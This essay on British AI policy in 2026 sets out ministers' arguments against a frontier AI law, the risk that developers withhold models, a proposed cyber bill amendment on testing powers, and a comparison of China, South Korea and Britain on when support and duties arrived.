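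In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), argued for going slowly on legislation. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833. He argued that the state needs experts as well as laws, and said that it would "legislate wherever necessary". This history supports having the AI Security Institute, but it also supports a law, because the inspectors had legal powers that the institute lacks. Narayan could not order developers to withhold a system, but he told them not to release one if they could not control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

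On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a much more industrial reason. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (2026) reported that he told the BBC Britain might lose access to frontier AI models if it passed a law on them. He also said that making rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reported that he rejected compulsory outside testing because Britain depends on American systems.

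### Could a law cost Britain its access?

There is some evidence that developers hold models back. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot have caused the 7%, although Smith blames regulation. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, a similar law in Britain would affect about four more releases per hundred. That would be a nuisance for British companies, and a serious one if the four included the best models, but much less serious than losing access.

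A developer that leaves Britain also gives up its customers there. Suppose a company makes £400 million a year in Britain and compulsory tests would cost it £20 million a year. It would lose far more by withdrawing than by taking the tests. But if it expected twenty other countries to copy Britain, each with its own tests, it could face another £400 million a year in costs, and it might withhold its models from Britain as a warning to the others. This supports the government's case for a single common standard through the G20.

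The institute's early access to unreleased models is easier to lose. Constantin reports that officials fear a new regulator could end it. A developer could stop sharing these models without losing any British customers, which is also why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a legal power to demand access. Its chair, Liam Byrne, told Reynolds in reply that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

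Britain also wants these companies to invest. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered possible spending on British data centres and a larger London office, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to set up an automated research laboratory in the country. Neither agreement openly makes investment conditional on light rules, but a minister hoping for a data centre can guess that its owner would dislike a new regulator. A country can therefore hold back from regulating in order to attract developers it does not have, much as Arizona did with self-driving cars.

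Other parts of the British state want more oversight of AI. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for pre-release testing to become normal. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

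The government's cyber security bill supports Breese's reading. In September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it as letting ministers inspect developers anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

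If Smith is right, the government has sought some of the powers that Reynolds argued against seven weeks later. The two positions are compatible if ministers accept compulsory testing for models used in power stations and hospitals but not for every public release. Ministers would still have to explain why developers would tolerate testing for those uses but leave if it applied to every release.

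### Duties before, with or after support

| | China | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support for domestic AI** | National plan since 2017 | In the Act, December 2024; model programme, August 2025 | £500 million Sovereign AI fund, first awards April 2026 |
| **Duties on developers** | Drafted April 2023, softened July 2023 | In the same Act; details settled in late 2025 | Promised July 2024, no bill |
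| **Order** | After general support, before Ernie Bot's public launch | With support; details after the state chose its teams | Support first, duties still unwritten |
| **Government's reason** | Equal emphasis on development and security | A foundation for later rules, with minimum regulation | No country can act alone; access to models |
| **Outsiders' reading** | Companies influenced the cuts | A moratorium on enforcement | Ministers are undecided; Parliament can set terms |

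China wrote its duties early but still weakened the draft before Baidu had opened its chatbot to the public, so officials were protecting a business they expected to grow. Even so, China is the only one of the three countries whose rules delay a release, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to check what a chatbot says. In South Korea and Britain, the main argument for strict rules is safety, which governments have so far found easier to postpone.

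South Korea will provide the clearest test of whether industrial strategy affects when rules are enforced. Its grace period could end as early as January 2027, when companies may already be selling models that the state helped them build. If the ministry extends the period without lowering its estimate of the risks, it will most likely be doing so to protect those companies.
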